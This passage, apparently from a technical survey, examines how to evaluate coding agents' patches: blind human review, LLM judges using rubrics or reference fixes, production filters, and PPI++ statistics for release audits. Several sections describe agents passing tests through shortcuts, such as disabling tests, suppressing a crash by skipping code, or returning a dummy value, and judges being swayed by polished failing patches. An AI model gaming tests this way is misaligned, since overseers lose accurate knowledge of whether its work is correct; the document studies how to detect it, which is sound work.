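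*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. This makes it easier to hide a patch's author from reviewers, at least for short fragments, though METR warns that maintainers might recognise an agent by its style. The drawback is that, according to Rahman and colleagues, developers in the same study did some of their checking more thoroughly when they knew a model had written the code. A team comparing two agents can avoid this drawback by telling reviewers that all the patches come from agents and withholding only which agent wrote which.

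Each patch needs two reviewers who work separately, because one reviewer's verdicts don't show how noisy they are. The same people should also grade both versions of the agent. Otherwise, if a strict reviewer gets most of the new version's patches, the difference between reviewers will look like a difference between versions. Seeing several patches for one issue could change a reviewer's standards, so METR spread those patches over separate rounds. It found no sign that later rounds were stricter or more lenient.

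Reviewers also need a written standard that specifies whether they are judging behaviour, readiness to merge, or each separately. A rubric for the particular bug can reduce disagreement. The standard should include an "unclear" option for patches whose correctness can't be determined from the issue, like the 51 that Wang and colleagues could not classify. Forcing a yes or no in those cases makes the labels look more certain than they are.

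When two reviewers disagree, a third person or a discussion can settle the label, but the team should still publish how often the reviewers first agreed. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed on 5% of patches or 30%. The team should also report agreement separately for each version of the agent, because if reviewers disagree more often about a new version's patches, that version may be harder to assess.

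Reviewers must be able to run the code and have enough time to test it properly. The maintainers in METR's study had no working test system. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run programs but had only ten minutes and tended to try simple cases. It would help if someone who hasn't seen the patches wrote tests in advance, because seeing an agent's code could bias them towards the cases it handles well.

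The record of which patches a project merged is a poor substitute for a review like this. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied human reviews of AI-written changes in public projects in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of this research, many of the changes had no human review, and the people who did get involved were often guiding the agent instead of inspecting its code.

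### An audit without labels

Li has prepared an audit that would meet several of these requirements, in which two people are to grade 489 patches blind. None of the 978 gradings had been filled in when Li posted the paper, which included the OpenHands follow-up, and no later version with human labels has appeared. Li says the findings should not count as a result about correctness as judged by humans until people have checked the test results.

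Completed labels would be most useful for the patches that failed their tests but that most of the judges accepted. If the audit covers the same 489 patches that GPT-5.5 re-examined, it will include 175 such patches. If the reviewers find that about a quarter of them work, the margin of error would be around plus or minus 6 points, which is small enough to show whether GPT-5.5's figure of 23.4% was roughly right.

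The labels would be less useful for determining whether bad tests produce the link between an agent's strength and false acceptance, because there are only five of these patches per agent, as in GPT-5.5's check. Even if the agents were split into a stronger and a weaker half, the difference between the halves in the share of working patches would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

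## Judges given rubrics, reference fixes or the repository

Most of the high error rates so far come from judges like Li's, which read only the issue and the patch. A judge might do much better if it also had a list of what a correct fix must do, the developers' fix, or notes from someone who had explored the repository. If so, teams could supply this information and would need less human review. Research groups and companies have built all three kinds of judge, but most of their published results cover a single agent or pool several agents.

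### Rubrics that people have checked

Google runs a repair agent on bugs reported by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as reading memory it never set. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* first measures how well people agree about the agent's patches. Three members of the Google team that wrote the paper judged 52 patches that made the failing test pass, covering five bugs. Each member wrote a separate rubric, or list of requirements for a valid fix, after reading the bug report and the developers' fix.

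The authors' verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters) of only 0.31. The authors disagreed about what had caused a bug, whether to accept unnecessary changes, and whether to enforce requirements unrelated to behaviour. When an author regraded the same patches with a colleague's rubric, the kappa between that author's two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement came from the rubrics.

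The three authors then discussed their differences and wrote one shared rubric for each bug. Three new raters used these rubrics on the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. One sample rubric concerns a variable that the program read before setting it. A valid patch must set the variable to the value that means "unset", do so in the class definition, and not work around the problem in the test. Under this rubric, a patch that behaves correctly could still be invalid because it sets the variable somewhere else.

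Writing such rubrics by hand takes a lot of work, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft one for each bug, using the bug report and the developers' fix. One developer edited each draft and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed needless demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they removed requirements that only the developers' fix would meet. Gemini then used the finished rubrics to judge patches.

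To test this judge, three authors labelled 115 patches for 48 bugs, using the refined rubrics and without seeing the judge's verdicts. They initially agreed on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion, labelling 44 patches valid and 71 invalid in total. The team also tested the judge with less help. The error rates below follow from the published precision and acceptance figures.

| What the judge had besides the bug report and patch | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
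|---|---|---|
| The developers' fix | 41% | 16% |
| A draft rubric in free form | 49% | 18% |
| A draft rubric that follows the team's template | 27% | 34% |
| A rubric refined by people | 31% | 7% |

With the refined rubric, the judge's Youden index was about 0.62, and its kappa with the human consensus was 0.57. According to the paper, the human edits helped the judge both accept good patches and reject bad ones, but the counts support only the first claim. After the edits, the judge accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches, up from 29, and 22 of the 71 invalid ones, up from about 19.

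The judge disagreed with the consensus on 25 patches. It overlooked a requirement in 10 cases and judged unnecessary changes differently in 9, and the rubric was ambiguous in the other 6. Most of its 22 wrong approvals were of patches that people also found hard to judge. It approved 14 of the 25 invalid patches that had initially divided the raters (56%), but only 8 of the 46 that all three had rejected (17%).

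These results are encouraging because every patch had already passed the test for its bug, so the invalid ones had faults that the test missed. Shen and colleagues' reviewers, which could run code, approved about half of such patches even at high effort. But the Google raters and the judge used the same refined rubrics, which probably raised their agreement and favoured those rubrics over the alternatives in the table. The patches all came from one agent, so the study doesn't show whether the judge would perform similarly on a newer agent's patches.

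The team also ran the judge on all 504 of the agent's patches that had passed their tests, and it rejected 219 (43.5%) as invalid. Most of these rejections cited a specific requirement in the rubric, and about a quarter cited a failure to address the root cause. Some were mistaken, including five that cited compilation errors in patches that had passed their tests. If the judge made errors at the same rates as on the 115 labelled patches, about 13 of the 219 rejections and about 100 of the 285 approvals were wrong, which would put the true share of invalid patches at around 61%.

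### Rubrics written from the repository

Google's method needs an existing fix and two developers for every bug. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Scale AI that needs neither. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it stood before the fix and writes a checklist, typically of about 20 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as disabling tests, and likely problems when the code runs. GPT-5 then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria met.

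A model writes more specific criteria when it explores the repository first. For one parser issue, a rubric written from the issue text alone required the patch to target the code that handles relational operators. After the same model explored the repository, its rubric required a method named `visit_Compare` in a particular class. The second criterion is much easier for a judge to check, but it would also count against a correct patch that solved the problem another way.

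The Scale team used two open models to generate 16 patches each for every Verified issue, then used a judge to choose the best. The table gives the share of issues that the chosen patches resolved, as reported in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Judge that saw only the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
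| Rubric written from the issue alone | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written from the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, a rubric written without the repository was no better than no rubric, so exploring the repository seems to account for the whole improvement. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, most of the improvement came from having any rubric at all. Writing the rubric without the repository lowered the score by only 1.4 points, less than the paper's margin of about 2.2 points for the score. The best rubric closed only 56% to 63% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one.

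The paper also reports an AUC of 0.886 for Qwen3-32B's patches against the tests, so a random passing patch outscores a random failing one about 89% of the time. But this figure pools all the issues, and the two patches usually address different issues. Suppose every patch for an easy issue scores 0.9 and nearly all of them pass, while every patch for a hard issue scores 0.4 and nearly all of them fail. The pooled AUC would be high even though the judge could not tell a good patch from a bad one on either issue. Comparing patches for the same issue is a better test of the judge.

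Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that rubrics catch faults that tests miss. One patch by Qwen3-32B stopped a crash in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, by returning a dummy box of zero size. It passed all the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. For passing patches that scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the unmet criteria as useful objections, such as a missed root cause, and the rest as low-value, for instance because they were redundant or too prescriptive. But GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics, and a model is likely to find its own objections reasonable, so this is weak evidence that the tests were at fault.

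### Rubric scores for fifteen systems

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested the Scale method on many more agents. They want teams that can't rely on tests to be able to compare agents on their own repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics to 7,291 patches from fifteen systems on SWE-bench's public leaderboard. Each rubric cost about 25 cents and each verdict about half a cent.

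Gerek and colleagues told the rubric writer to include only criteria that any correct fix could meet. They tuned these instructions automatically, using test results from 85 of the 500 issues.

On the 400 issues that had both passing and failing patches, the AUC within an issue averaged 0.826. It was 0.838 on issues not used for tuning, so the tuning did not inflate the result. The rubrics still had some bias towards the developers' own fixes. The AUC was 0.872 for successful patches that resembled the developers' fix and 0.763 for those that did not. The model that wrote the rubrics was not given that fix, but it may have memorized some fixes during training.

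The gap between the scores of passing and failing patches varied widely by system. On average, passing patches scored 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest of the fifteen systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. Passing patches averaged between 0.77 and 0.88 whichever system wrote them, but failing patches from stronger systems scored higher. The rank correlation between a system's resolve rate and the average score of its failing patches was 0.968, and it was still 0.950 when Gerek and colleagues compared only failing patches for the same issue.

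This matches the pattern Li found, although the judges here were different and had much better information about the repository. It suggests that the link with agent strength is not limited to judges without repository context. A team that accepted every patch above a fixed score would probably accept a much larger share of the strongest system's failures than of the weakest system's. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because both use Verified issues and take their labels from test results.

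Gerek and colleagues interpret the pattern more favourably. A rubric score measures how many requirements a patch meets, and a patch can meet most of them and still fail a test. If strong systems' failing patches come closer to working, they should score higher. The test records partly support this. Among the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8% passed at least some of the tests that the fix had to make pass, compared with 29.8% for the strongest. Li's analysis had no measure of near misses, so this adds evidence that the faults in strong agents' failed patches are smaller.

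Near misses of this kind do not explain the whole pattern. Most failing patches (2,999 of 3,606) passed none of the previously failing tests that the fix had to make pass, and in that group the correlation between resolve rate and average score was also 0.968. Those patches may have differed in ways that the tests could not detect, or the stronger systems' patches may only have looked better to the judge. The test results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

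The scores are also too noisy to be much use for judging a single patch from a strong system. When Gerek and colleagues generated a new rubric for the same issue, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average, more than the difference in score between the strongest system's passing and failing patches. Averaging over hundreds of issues removes much of this noise from a ranking of systems, but not a bias towards stronger systems' failing patches.

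### Judges that see the developers' fix

In the Google study, showing the judge the developers' fix worked less well than a refined rubric. Other researchers have tried to make better use of the fix by asking the judge several different questions about it. SWE-Judge, which Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, introduced, has five strategies:

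- Score the code directly, with or without the reference solution.
- Score it, then check the reasons for the score and revise it.
- Judge whether the code does the same thing as the reference.
- Write tests, then judge whether the code would pass them.
- List what makes the reference correct, then look for those properties in the code.

SWE-Judge chooses a combination of strategies for each dataset and merges their scores. The reference labels were human ratings or test results, depending on the dataset. SWE-Judge's correlation with them was 5.9% to 183.8% higher than earlier automatic measures achieved, in relative terms, so raising a correlation from 0.30 to 0.60 would count as 100%. On code generation and program repair, SWE-Judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

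There are several reasons not to apply this result to coding agents' patches. The datasets are mostly short pieces of code and comments, and only one contains patches. The test-writing strategy never runs its tests, and Yadavally and colleagues' judge, which also had to predict test results by reading, missed about nine in ten failures. Correlation is also the wrong measure here, because a judge that scored every piece of code one point too high would have the same correlation as one that scored them all correctly. A high correlation over a whole dataset can also hide a bias towards one model's code.

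In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and tested whether agents could fix them. An agent can stop a crash by skipping the code that crashes, so Gemini 3 Flash also compared each patch with the developers' fix and voted nine times on whether the two were equivalent. Its instructions defined equivalent patches as having the same structure and logic, apart from variable names.

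Huang and colleagues checked this judge against other researchers' manual comparisons for 79 bugs. Its accuracy was about 90% and its F1 score 83%. Assuming one patch per bug, it made about 8 errors and correctly recognised about 20 equivalent patches. Even if all 8 errors were wrong approvals, the false-acceptance rate would be about 14%, far below the rates of patch-only judges.

However, the judge achieves this accuracy when deciding whether a patch is equivalent to the developers' fix, which is easier than deciding whether it works. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes, but only 19.9% of its patches stopped the crash and were equivalent to the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its rate of valid patches lies somewhere between those figures. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 70.2% and 14.7%. The ranges overlap almost completely, so neither the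 crash tests nor the judge establishes which model wrote more valid patches.

The comparison was still informative in one experiment. When Huang and colleagues let an agent test its patches as it worked, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of equivalent patches hardly changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%. Some of the additional successful patches probably only suppressed the crash.

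The manual labels came from patches by an agent described in 2025, but Huang and colleagues used the judge on agents with newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. The judge's 90% accuracy may not hold for these agents, which is a case of transported calibration. A strict test of equivalence probably makes it harder for a convincing patch to mislead the judge, but confirming this would require labels for the newer agents' patches.

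### Filters in production

Meta's repair system, described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, uses a small Llama model as a judge to screen patches before engineers review them. The judge's prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. It had none of the reference material that the other judges in this section used.

On the 244 patches that Meta's engineers had labelled, the judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and accepted the other 115, a false-acceptance rate of 61%. It also rejected 11 of the 57 acceptable patches. Its Youden index was about 0.19.

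The paper emphasises that about 87% of the patches the judge rejected were unacceptable (its results table lists this figure under the wrong class). But 77% of all the patches were unacceptable, so discarding patches at random would have been right 77% of the time. Filtering raised the share of acceptable patches only from 23% to 29%. The team also used these 244 patches to calibrate the judge, so the judge may do somewhat worse on others.

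Even a weak filter like this one can be useful, as it would spare engineers 83 of 244 reviews, though it would also reject 11 good patches. From February to April 2025, the full system sent 1,589 patches to engineers, who merged 405 of them (25.5%). These figures don't show how much the judge helped, because Meta did not report a comparison without it and the patches also had to pass tests. Engineers also turned down some patches for reasons unrelated to quality. In a sample of 100 review comments, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently.

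Meta's figures also cover only one agent. If a new version's bad patches were more convincing, the filter would let more of them through, and the company might notice only when its engineers started rejecting a larger share of the patches that passed.

Snowflake, a data company, gives its judge a smaller role when it compares coding agents on its own code. According to its *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the judge helps shortlist merged changes that would make good tasks, and people then validate the tasks. Hidden tests decide whether an agent's patch passes, so the judge's errors can affect which tasks enter the benchmark but not the grade of any patch.

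### How FrontierCode predicts a maintainer's decision

METR's maintainers turned down many patches that passed the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built to predict such decisions automatically by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for their own repositories and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

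Many of the checks run code. The grader runs the maintainers' tests and the project's build and style checks. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail because the bug is still there. It can check which files and how many lines the patch changed. A language model judges qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

On complex tasks, a model also adapts the tests to the agent's patch, for instance by changing a function name. This would help in cases like the pylint task, where the tests required a name that wasn't in the issue. But the model could accidentally remove the part of a test that would have caught a real fault.

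In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so a behavioural test would have passed the patch. But a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the others. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

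Cognition checked the criteria for faults by having each task's author try to get a good score with a deliberately wrong solution, and try to write a valid solution that the criteria would reject. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were well spread. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's error rate is 81% lower than that of other benchmarks, but they define this figure inconsistently. In one place it covers only wrong solutions that pass and the comparison is with SWE-Bench Pro. In another it covers all grading errors and the comparison is with several leading benchmarks.

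Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but has larger tasks from more repositories and 43% more blockers. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as requiring an agent to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, not only where the user noticed it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in the October results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the merged code did not handle. FrontierCode may therefore be stricter than the maintainers were at the time, and they might have accepted some of the patches that fail it.

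The maintainers define the standard, but they don't read each agent's patch. A FrontierCode score is therefore a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, and Lu and colleagues support its accuracy with an analysis of agents' trajectories rather than a blind maintainer review like METR's. The scores also don't show whether the graders make more mistakes on some models' patches than on others'. This is a bigger concern for the criteria that a language model grades, because a polished patch from a strong model could receive undeserved credit. It is less of a concern for fixed tests, although test results can also be biased toward some agents.

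## How many human labels a judge can save

A judge whose errors vary between agents can still be useful if people label some of the same patches. The labels show how far off the judge's comparison of the agents is, and its verdicts on tasks without labels can make the corrected comparison more precise. How many labels this saves depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels.

### A paired audit

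Li recommends basing release decisions on a paired audit. Suppose both versions of an agent have attempted the same 250 tasks. The team draws 80 of these at random and obtains reference labels for both versions' patches, 160 in all, from tests or reviewers. Each task scores +1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. The average score estimates the new version's gain. If the new version alone solved 8 of the 80 tasks and the old version alone solved 6, the estimated gain is 2/80, or 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

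Using the same tasks for both versions of an agent saves a lot of labelling, even without a judge. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and in Li's version pairs the correlation between their outcomes was typically about 0.6. With that correlation, the variance of the estimated gain is about 60% lower than if the team had labelled a separate random set of tasks for each version.

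### Adding the judge's verdicts

A judge can cheaply grade both versions on all 250 tasks. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines these verdicts with the labels. Let *L* be the labelled gain on the 80 sampled tasks, *g* the judged gain on the same 80, and *G* the judged gain on the whole pool. The estimate is

*G* + (*L* − *g*).

Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 10 points on the labeled sample and 8 points on the pool. The human labels show a gain of only 2.5 points on the sample, so the judge's scores overstated it by 7.5 points. PPI subtracts those 7.5 points from the pool's 8 and estimates a gain of 0.5 points.

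Rewriting the same formula as *L* + (*G* − *g*) shows why the judge's bias cancels. The team drew the tasks at random, so the judged gain on the sample equals, on average, the judged gain on the pool, and *G* − *g* averages zero. If the judge is too lenient with the new version's failures, *G* and *g* rise by the same amount on average, so *G* − *g* still averages zero. The team therefore doesn't need to know why the judge errs, or on which version.

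This works only if the sample is random, so a team that labels whichever patches are quickest to review loses the guarantee. Random sampling also doesn't correct bias in the labels. If the tests or reviewers favour one version, the estimate will be biased towards that version.

PPI can be less precise than using the labels alone, because it gives full weight to the judge's verdicts even when they are mostly noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight *w*:

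*L* + *w* × (*G* − *g*).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. In this form, the best weight is the covariance between the labelled and judged differences on a task, divided by the variance of the judged differences. The team can estimate both from the labelled sample. Li's published results imply a best weight of roughly 0.2 for a typical judge of code patches. In the example, a weight of 0.2 gives 2.5 + 0.2 × (8 − 10) = 2.1 points, close to the labelled gain of 2.5.

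In simulations of scoring a single model, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI. When the judge correctly labeled 60% of successes and 60% of failures (a Youden index of 0.2), the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

### The limit on what a judge can save

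Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With the best weight and a very large number of judged tasks, PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its value with labels alone. Each label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Judging more tasks would not raise this limit, because only the labels give information about the part of the outcome that the verdicts fail to predict.

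For a single agent's success rate, ρ follows from quantities introduced earlier:

ρ = *J* × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*) ],

where *J* is the Youden index, *p* the true success rate and *q* the judged rate. The judge in the first worked example had an index of 0.25 and approved 80% of the patches from an agent that solved 60% of its issues. Its ρ is therefore 0.31, and 100 labels combined with its verdicts are worth about 110 without them.

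Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat PPI++ here if the tasks are a random sample and the method uses only the labels and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdict matches the label at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. The judge can then at most double the value of each label.

Suppose a model succeeds on 99 tasks out of 100, and a judge's verdicts are also right 99 times out of 100. At best, the judge catches the one failure and wrongly rejects one success. Despite its 99% accuracy, only half of its rejections are correct, and ρ² is just under 0.5.

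A judge that often agrees with human labels may still save none of them. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers, the verdicts match the labels 82% of the time and have the right average, yet ρ is zero. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge is certain to rank two models that differ by 2 points correctly only if it agrees with the labels more than 99% of the time for each model.

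The factor of two is an upper limit, and actual savings are often much smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chat answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. In earlier work they reviewed, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

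The judge in the worked example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, since it judges 68% of the patches correctly and the agent succeeds on 60%. A saving of more than a factor of two is therefore possible in principle for this agent, but the judge's low Youden index keeps the actual saving to about 10%.

A much better judge could save most of the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, which a judge might plausibly do when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The judge of computer-use agents in *CUA-Universe*, which could see the results of the agent's actions, had a kappa of 0.94 with human labels. If its correlation with them is about the same, 100 human labels combined with the judge's would estimate a single agent's success rate as precisely as more than 800 human labels alone.

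### Why comparisons gain less

Fiedler points out that teams often reuse a judge built to score one model when they compare two. The judge usually saves fewer labels in a comparison, because only tasks where the two versions' outcomes differ count for or against the new version.

For example, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 had different test outcomes on 41 of Li's 250 issues. Suppose a judge approves 90% of successes and 65% of failures for both versions, and that its errors on the two patches for an issue are independent. On the 41 issues, it would approve only the successful patch about 13 times and only the failed one about 3 times. On the other 209, where both versions succeeded or both failed, it would approve one patch and reject the other about 52 times. In total, the judge would approve just one of the two patches on about 68 issues, but that patch would be the only successful one on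 only about 13 of them.

Li derived a formula for the loss. Let *r* be the correlation between the two versions' outcomes and *e* the correlation between the judge's errors on their patches for the same task. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions, and their outcomes and the judge's errors are equally variable, then

extra value per label in a comparison = extra value per label for one score × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *e*).

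The extra value is 1/(1 − ρ²) − 1. When *r* is 0.6 and errors are independent, a comparison gets 40% of the benefit that a single score gets. This share rises if the judge often makes the same mistake on both patches, because those mistakes cancel. In Li's data, the typical share was 47% for code patches and 45% for web agents. The formula is only a rough guide because the judges had unequal error rates.

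The table shows the value of 100 labels at several correlations. The first four are medians from Li's data.

| Use of the judge | Correlation with the labels | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two coding agents | 0.21 | 105 |
| Scoring one coding agent | 0.31 | 111 |
| Comparing two web agents | 0.46 | 127 |
| Scoring one web agent | 0.62 | 162 |
| Dorner and colleagues' limit | 0.71 | 200 |
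| A hypothetical excellent judge | 0.90 | 526 |

A judge saves few human labels until its correlation with them is quite high. Doubling the correlation from 0.21 to 0.42 would make 100 human labels with the judge as informative as 121 without it, up from 105.

### Simulated audits

Li tested paired audits on the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, for which all the test results are known. Each simulation revealed the results for a random sample of tasks, calculated a 95% interval for the new version's gain, and checked whether the interval contained the actual gain on the whole pool. Li did the same with the expert labels for web agents. The table gives the average full width of the interval for samples of 80 tasks.

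| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Labels and judge, ordinary PPI | 19.8 points | 17.6 points |
| Labels and judge, PPI++ | 14.2 points | 13.8 points |

Using PPI++ to combine the judge's verdicts with human labels made the confidence interval about 5% narrower for coding agents and 13% narrower for web agents. For the coding agents, having people label about five more tasks would have had the same effect. Ordinary PPI, which lacks the tuning step in PPI++, made the interval wider on both datasets, so a team that skips the tuning would do better to use the human labels alone.

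For coding agents, the intervals contained the true gain 94.3% of the time with labels alone and 94.1% with PPI++, close to the intended 95%. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained it in 80% of the comparisons. For customer-service agents, the figure was 75% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks. In audits of 20 tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained the true gain only about 90% of the time, because the weight was a rough estimate with so few tasks.

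Li tried two ways to get more out of the judge. One was to label more of the tasks on which the judge's verdicts for the two versions differed. This gave a width of 15.0 points for coding agents, no better than ignoring the judge. The other was to average the verdicts of three judges, which raised the value of 100 labels in a comparison from about 108 to 115. (These are averages, so the first is slightly higher than the median in the earlier table.)

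Savings were also small outside Li's data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of how to measure AI performance on occupational tasks, compared judges' scores with workers' labels. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the labels, so they could reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%. In practice, the tuned method's effect on the standard error ranged from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase.

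Li's coding simulations used test results as labels. A judge might agree with human reviewers more or less closely than it agrees with tests, so the number of human labels it saves could differ.

### How many tasks to label

The number of labels a team needs depends on how small a gain it wants to detect. For a pool of *N* tasks, Li gives this approximate formula for the number of tasks to label:

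*n* = 1 / [ 1/*N* + Δ² / (7.85 × *S*² × (1 − ρ²)) ].

Here Δ is the gain to detect, and *S*² is the variance of the task differences. If δ is the share of tasks on which the versions' outcomes differ, *S*² is very close to δ − Δ². The number 7.85 corresponds to a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of Δ.

Suppose the pool has 300 tasks, the old and new versions have different outcomes on 25% of them, and the new version is 5 points better. *S*² is then about 0.248. Without a judge, ρ is 0 and the team has to label 217 tasks, or 434 patches. A judge with a ρ of 0.46, the median for comparing web agents, reduces this to 202 tasks, a saving of 7%. A judge with a ρ of 0.21, the median for coding agents, reduces it to 214.

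If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every patch, labelling 217 tasks takes about 145 hours. The web-agent judge would save 10 of those hours, and the coding judge would save 2.

These numbers are as low as they are only because the pool is small. Once reviewers have labelled 217 of 300 tasks, the other 83 can't change the result much. But the answer then applies only to those 300 tasks, and a team usually wants to know which version will do better on the issues its users bring next. For future tasks, the term 1/*N* disappears and the formula becomes

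*n* = 7.85 × (δ − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) / Δ².

The same 5-point gain now requires 778 labelled tasks without a judge and 613 with a judge whose ρ is 0.46. The second figure holds only if the judge has graded far more tasks than the reviewers have. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so it is too small for this comparison with or without a judge.

The example's rate of differing outcomes is somewhat pessimistic. In Li's 20 version pairs, outcomes differed on 10% to 28% of tasks, with an average of 18%. At 18%, detecting a 5-point gain on future tasks takes about 560 labelled tasks without a judge. The size of the gain matters much more than this rate. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 190 labelled tasks, even if outcomes differ on 25% of tasks.

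### What a fixed labelled set can detect

A team may hope to avoid new labels by keeping one set of human-labelled outputs and having the judge re-score it regularly. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026, not the Li behind the coding-agent study) develops a careful version of this method. It helps when a provider changes the model behind a judge without notice, because a drop in scores could then come from either the product or the judge.

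Yitao Li used a statistical test to track whether the gap between a judge's scores and human labels had changed, on chat answers and on summaries. In the main set-up, the judge re-scored one of 200 human-labelled items for every five new items it monitored. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

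Yitao Li also made the judge stricter by changing its prompt, so the product appeared to get worse. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and in all 120 on summaries.

The method can tell the two causes apart because the labelled items never change. Changes in the product cannot affect the judge's scores on them, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap. For the same reason, the set cannot reveal errors on a new version's patches. If the judge approves 50% of the old version's failures and 65% of the new version's, it will still approve 50% of the failures in a fixed set of old patches, and the monitor will correctly report no change in the judge. Yitao Li's monitor of the product would also miss the new version's inflated score, because it sounds an alarm only when scores fall.

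A fixed set of human labels is still useful for checking that scores from different months are comparable, but it needs to be renewed occasionally because the team's labeling standard may have changed.

### A release procedure

Li's recommendations and the evidence on tests and reviewers suggest the following procedure:

1. Before looking at any scores, decide what counts as success and how large a gain would matter. Use the formula to work out how many tasks to label.
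2. Run both versions on the same tasks, and have the judge grade all the patches in the same period so that a change in the judge can't affect only one version. Use the judged difference to choose which new versions deserve an audit. A small judged difference doesn't rule out a real gain.
3. If the tests are good enough for the chosen standard, run them on every task for both versions. The team then needs neither a sample nor a judge. If the tests are missing, too weak or too strict, draw a random sample of tasks and have independent reviewers label both versions' patches.
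4. Estimate the gain with PPI++. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum and recommends the slightly wider intervals based on Student's *t* distribution.
5. Ship the new version on the strength of the audit only if the whole interval lies above zero. If the interval includes zero, the team can label more tasks or decide on other grounds, such as cost or speed.
6. Record the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for each version, but don't use them to correct the next version's score, since transported calibration can magnify the judge's errors.

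A team that may want to label more tasks later should plan for it from the start, because checking the result after every few labels and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces many false findings. In an extreme case that Yitao Li measured, repeating a standard test after every new observation produced a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chat answers where nothing had changed.

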